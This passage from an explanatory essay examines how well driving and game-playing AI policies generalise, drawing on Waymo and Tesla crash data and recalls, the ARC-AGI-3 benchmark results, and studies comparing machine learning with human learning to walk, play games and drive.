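| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The percentage reduction in crashes relative to human drivers shows no sign of collapsing in Austin and Atlanta, the newest of the five cities. But it is a poor measure of how well the software adapts, because the human crash rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does. Waymo's rate was higher in Atlanta than in Phoenix, yet its percentage reduction was also larger, because human drivers crash more often in Atlanta.

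Atlanta's result comes from about seven crashes. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.33 to 1.67 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's true rate there could be half or twice its rate across all five cities. The data rule out a very large drop in safety in Atlanta, but not a substantial one. The comparison excludes the other ten or so cities Waymo had reached by August, where any effect of unfamiliar roads should be strongest.

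Waymo's expansion is also far from a controlled experiment, because Waymo chooses the cities, maps the roads before it starts and decides when the cars may drive. It also updates the software in every city during the expansion, so the cars in Atlanta start with a different policy from the one trained in Phoenix. To isolate the effect of the city, Waymo would have to run the same software on similar trips in old and new cities.

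The recalls show that the location of a failure can be misleading about its cause. Waymo traced the original school-bus fault to a software release, although many of the recorded violations happened in Austin and Atlanta, which were new cities for its service. The freeway failures happened in Phoenix and the Bay Area, where Waymo has the most experience, but years of driving on city streets there had not prepared the system for construction on freeways.

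### Tesla's record

Tesla launched robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. By then it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, but had asked the regulator to withhold the descriptions, so outsiders could not tell how many the software had caused. Waymo's crash reports include such descriptions, and the company publishes its mileage by city.

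A direct comparison of the two companies' crash rates would therefore be unreliable. An employee who intervenes can prevent a crash, which makes the software look safer than it is. But robotaxi companies have to report very minor contacts that human drivers rarely report to the police, so comparing Tesla's 14 reported crashes with police data on human drivers would make it look worse than it is. There were also too few crashes to calculate a precise rate.

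Tesla's customers have driven much further with Full Self-Driving, but always with a person responsible for the car. Tesla publishes favourable figures on miles driven between collisions. These cover the software and the driver together, so they can't show how often the software would crash without supervision.

NHTSA's main investigations of the software also concern supervised cars. In October 2024 it began to examine crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million vehicles after reports that cars had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. The visibility investigation is directly relevant to Tesla's decision to rely only on cameras, because glare and fog can affect all the cameras at once.

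### Whether more driving data will cover rare events

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data because of the long tail of unusual situations. A fleet of customers' cars can collect that much data far sooner than a robotaxi service can.

Driving more miles exposes a fleet to more rare events, but no fixed distance covers them all. If 1,000 kinds of hazard each occur once in 10 billion miles on average, a fleet that drives 10 billion miles will miss about 370 of them. The policy may handle some of those by generalising from similar hazards, since one that can handle a mattress and a ladder on the road may also handle a sofa. The number of miles driven does not measure this ability.

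Waymo objects that recordings of human driving, however numerous, are no substitute for experience of driving without a human. The mathematics of compounding errors supports this. Even when the policy is driving, a supervisor who takes over early cuts short the situations the policy's mistakes create. Waymo also argues for several types of sensor and separate safety checks, which can help in situations the training data never included.

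However, the recalls weaken both companies' arguments. Waymo had more driverless experience than any other US company, as well as lidar, maps and safety checks, but its cars still entered closed lanes after two software updates. Most of these failures involved hazards that had been recorded before. The cars recognised the flood water and often stopped for the school buses, then made the wrong decision. More pictures of water would not necessarily have helped, because the system also needed to learn that slowing down was not enough.

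Driving many miles helped Waymo find its mistakes, though the evidence came from cars that had driven past school buses with their stop arms out. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known incident on 22 September 2025, and engineers had identified the cause by the end of October. A small test fleet might have taken years to meet enough stopped buses to reveal the pattern.

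## Comparisons with human learning

People often explain learned policies by comparing them with human skill. An experienced driver steers round a pothole in a fraction of a second without consulting a rule. The driver improves with practice on many kinds of road, and performs worse on ice or when driving on the other side of the road. The same is true of a policy that steers a car. The comparison is most useful if it also predicts how policies fail, which depends on how similar the two are.

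### Practice, variety and falls

Infants learn to walk from a large amount of their own experience. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph and colleagues (2012) filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months at play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour. Like the rollouts in DAgger, this practice includes the states that follow the learner's own mistakes, but unlike in DAgger, no expert labels them.

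Infants walk along varied paths, with many curves, stops and starts. Ossmy and colleagues (2018), in *Variety Wins*, trained simulated football-playing robots to walk along paths recorded from infants. These robots consistently beat teams that had trained on straight lines, circles and squares. Varied practice also helped children in a 1978 experiment by Kerr and Booth. Eight-year-olds who practised throwing beanbags at targets two and four feet away were then more accurate at three feet than children who had practised only at three feet. Later studies of varied practice in people had mixed results.

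Human skills can also fail to carry over to a new situation. In a 1997 study by Adolph, infants with weeks of crawling experience learned to avoid slopes that were too steep for them. When the same infants began to walk, they stepped over the edge of steep slopes, where an experimenter caught them, and they had to learn again which slopes were safe.

### A video game without familiar cues

Adults bring far more knowledge to a new task than an untrained network does. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. In their game, the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, collects a key and reaches a door. The researchers changed the game's appearance in some versions but kept the layout, reward and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

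| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder a different colour | 7.6 | 14.8 |
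| All of these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

Players used familiar pictures to work out what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were drawn as plain blocks. More general assumptions mattered even more, such as that distinct objects are worth visiting and similar-looking things behave alike. Many people gave up on the hardest version, so its average time of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty.

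Dubey and colleagues compared people with a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions when the game used familiar pictures and about 6,500 when it didn't. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases because it had no prior knowledge of what the pictures showed.

Visual knowledge explains only part of this gap. People took about 11 times as long to finish the larger game when they could not use this knowledge, but the agent needed over 1,000 times as many actions as people in the smaller game. At about 3,000 actions a minute, even 20 minutes of play is only 60,000 actions. The players still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. They could also remember what they had tried and reason about it, but the experiment does not separate the effects of these advantages.

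### Learning Atari games in minutes

Older reinforcement learning programs needed weeks of play to learn an Atari game. The Deep Q-Network (2015) trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of play. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) compares this with how quickly two of its authors learned Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. One scored 3,520 points after about five minutes and 7,810 after 15. The other reached 6,710 within 20 minutes. Both beat the human expert's score in the Deep Q-Network study. Two researchers are not a representative sample of the public, but *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) cites an experiment by Tsividis and colleagues (2017) as showing that people learned Atari games orders of magnitude faster than the deep reinforcement learning programs of the time, even when compared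 at the same level of performance.

Later programs closed much of this gap. In 2021, Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each, roughly 500 times less than the Deep Q-Network had, and its median score was slightly above that of a human tester. EfficientZero learns to predict the results of its actions and uses these predictions to plan, so it learns more from each minute of play. People still make useful progress within a few minutes, but reinforcement learning no longer always needs thousands of times more play than they do.

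*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes another program, EMPA, which started with some of people's assumptions and learned 90 Atari-style games about as efficiently as they did, each within minutes. EMPA searches for the rules of a game, such as which objects kill the player, and uses them to plan. Its designers gave it a language for describing objects and their interactions, so it did not have to discover that games contain objects. Its success supports Dubey and colleagues' finding that such assumptions matter, but does not show how a network could acquire them from data.

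### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, general-purpose AI models overtook most people at learning one type of unfamiliar game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents 135 turn-based puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones, so the games test compositional generalisation.

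The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model finishes it in a actions, the model earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore earns 25%. Later levels count for more. A model that uses five times the baseline number of actions has to stop.

The table gives scores with two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model keep notes between moves, while the provider's harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

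| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. The July score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

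The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that members of the public completed 42% of their attempts at the 25 public games (145 of 342). All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The baseline for each level excludes anyone who failed to complete that level, so a model that scores close to 100% is doing better than a typical person.

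Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the highest score came from the harness, the software around the model. The harness clearly mattered, since in July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6's score tripled when it kept its reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. But these settings give the model memory, not a strategy for any game. People also remember the reasoning behind their last move, so the score with memory seems fairer to compare with human scores.

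In early tests, researchers used a harness containing strategies that they had built around a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. The foundation therefore keeps most of its games secret and deliberately makes them different from the public ones.

The models succeeded by working out explicit rules, unlike a driver steering round a pothole without thinking. GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in its own shorthand. Earlier, in *Schema* (2026), Zeng and colleagues had made unchanged models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything observed so far and plan with it. Their system scored about 99% across all 183 levels of the public games, although they reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

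These results apply only partly to robots. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions but not the time spent thinking, and a car can't pause for a minute between steering commands. The models had also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they learned efficiently within each game but not overall. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that building such models of a game is impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is.

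### Twenty hours of driving practice

People often argue that human learning is superior because a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Yann LeCun, for example, uses this figure in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Many learners need longer. According to British government guidance, the average is 67 hours, made up of 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice.

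The figure also excludes almost everything the teenager already knows. A 16-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has spent about 82,000 hours seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Half an hour a day in the back of a car adds up to about 2,900 hours of watching traffic. Learners already know what a pedestrian is, why a child might follow a ball, and that a heavy object takes time to stop. In lessons they mainly learn to connect this knowledge to the pedals, the steering wheel and the rules of the road.

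Anyone comparing practice times also has to specify the skill. ALVINN learned to follow a road from about five minutes of human driving, much faster than a teenager would, but it could not handle junctions or cyclists.

New drivers are still learning when they pass the test. McCartt and colleagues (2003) estimated the risk of a first crash at about 5% in a US teenager's first month with a licence, compared with an average of 2.5% per month over the next 11 months. In Canada, Mayhew and colleagues (2003) found that novices' crash rate fell by about 41% over the first seven months. Novices may also change how far and where they drive over time, so practice may not explain the whole decline.

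The initial risk is high partly because novices driving alone meet situations that a supervising adult would have prevented. During lessons, the adult warns the learner about hazards and sometimes takes the wheel, as the human supervisor does in HG-DAgger. More supervised practice seems to help. After Sweden allowed learners to start at 16, those who did so practised for about 118 hours instead of fewer than 50, and Gregersen and colleagues (2000) found that their later crash risk was about 40% lower. These learners chose to start early, so they may also have differed in other ways.

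The 20-hour figure is therefore a poor measure of how much experience safe driving requires, though it is good evidence that prior knowledge makes new skills quicker to learn. The teenager's lessons are more comparable to the additional training of a pretrained policy such as GEN-1, which needed an hour of robot data per task.

### How a correction spreads to other movements

Experiments on reaching movements give a more direct comparison, because they measure which untrained movements change after a person learns a correction. In one version of a task used by Krakauer and colleagues (2000), people moved a cursor to targets while a computer changed how far the cursor travelled for a given hand movement. People who learned to correct for this change with a single target could do the same for targets at other distances and in other directions.

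In the other version, the cursor's path was rotated relative to the hand's. People who practised with one target could correct for this at other distances in the same direction, but not in other directions. They learned the rotation as a whole only after practising in several directions. Similarly, extra training with moved cameras helped Fei and colleagues' robot policy much less with new starting poses.

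People can also correct their movements faster by using a deliberate strategy. Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) told people about a 45-degree rotation and advised them to aim at a neighbouring target, 45 degrees to the side. The advice worked immediately, but their movements then gradually drifted off target because an unconscious process kept adding a correction to the deliberate one.

A behaviour-cloned policy resembles unconscious human learning more than deliberate strategy. The analogy with human learning is therefore strongest for practised movements and habits, and much weaker when a person notices a problem, works out the cause and decides to act differently.

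### Differences of degree

People start with more prior knowledge than learned policies do, but pretraining supplies some of it. Lin and colleagues' pouring policy scored almost zero without its pretrained visual network, while people's performance fell less when Dubey and colleagues removed the visual cues from their game. With enough pretraining, π0.7 succeeded at folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot about as often as human operators did on their first attempts. Pretraining still provides little information about weight, friction and touch, which infants learn about through thousands of steps and falls. More varied robot data should narrow this gap, although nobody knows how much is needed.

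People and policies also differ in how well they recognise that a situation is new. A driver who sees something strange on the road often slows down before identifying it. Behaviour cloning does not train a policy to detect unfamiliar images, so developers have to add detectors or record demonstrations of cautious behaviour. But people do not reliably notice unfamiliar things either. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for signs of cancer. Twenty did not notice the gorilla, although it was about 48 times the size of a typical nodule.

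Human experts also apply habits where they don't belong. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave chess players positions that could be won by a familiar method or a quicker, less familiar one. The familiar method often stopped experts from finding the quicker one and reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. Their error resembles that of a robot arm that carries out its usual task after receiving a new instruction. However, the strongest chess players were the least affected, whereas KataGo lost to the adversary's rings of stones despite its superhuman skill.

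### Differences that come from training

People can learn a cause from a single event. A driver whose car slides on wet leaves may conclude that wet leaves are slippery and slow down at the next patch, even when riding a bicycle. In behaviour cloning, the same event is one example among perhaps millions and has almost no effect on the policy. Reinforcement learning will eventually teach the policy to slow down if sliding reduces the reward enough, but usually only after many slides. This weakness comes from how developers train current control policies, since neither method requires the policy to identify why the car slid.

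Models that reason in words show that a machine can learn this way. The best models on ARC-AGI-3 infer rules from a few actions, and a robot could in principle use a similar model to interpret a surprising event. The explanation would then have to affect the robot's movements in time, and Alpamayo-R1 showed that better explanations do not guarantee better driving. People's explanations can also be wrong, as when a driver blames the leaves for a slide caused by worn tyres.

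Most policies also do not learn permanently from mistakes made in use. When people practise reaching for a target, each error slightly changes their next movement. A robot's parameters usually stay fixed until its developer releases an update, so it can repeat the same error until then. For this reason, KataGo kept losing to the ring attack. Prompting partly addresses the problem, since GEN-1.5 can attempt a task after one demonstration, but the demonstration has no effect once it leaves the model's 30-second input.

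An agent can retain what it learns for longer by writing it down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests ideas about a game with a few actions at a time, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. It can consult these files after the original observations have left its input. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training its parameters on the test games. A household robot could keep similar notes about a drawer that sticks, although a physical skill, such as how hard to pull, is harder to put into words.

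Developers could instead update the parameters after every mistake, but a change that fixes one error can damage another skill, as happened with wine bottles in Korniak and colleagues' experiments. They would also have to retest a car after each change. Fixed parameters are therefore partly a safety choice rather than an unavoidable property of neural networks. People do not always learn from one mistake either. Infants who had just begun to walk repeatedly stepped over the edge of steep slopes.

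Cars in a fleet can make identical errors because the same parameters are copied into every car. If 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new arrangement of cones, about ten will misread it. If 1,000 cars run the same software, and that software has a 1% chance of misreading the arrangement, the expected number of mistakes is also ten, but usually no car makes the mistake and occasionally all 1,000 do. Real cars approach the cones from different angles, so their errors would be less uniform, but seven Waymo cars did drive into closed freeway lanes on the same day. Running different policies in different cars would spread the risk, but the developer would have to test each policy.

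Developers can also copy a correction to every vehicle in a fleet, which they cannot do with human drivers. Waymo sent its school-bus update to the whole fleet in under two weeks, while every new group of teenage drivers has to learn the same lessons from the beginning. But the quality of a correction depends on how well its developer understands the mistake, and an update that introduces a new fault reaches the whole fleet just as quickly.
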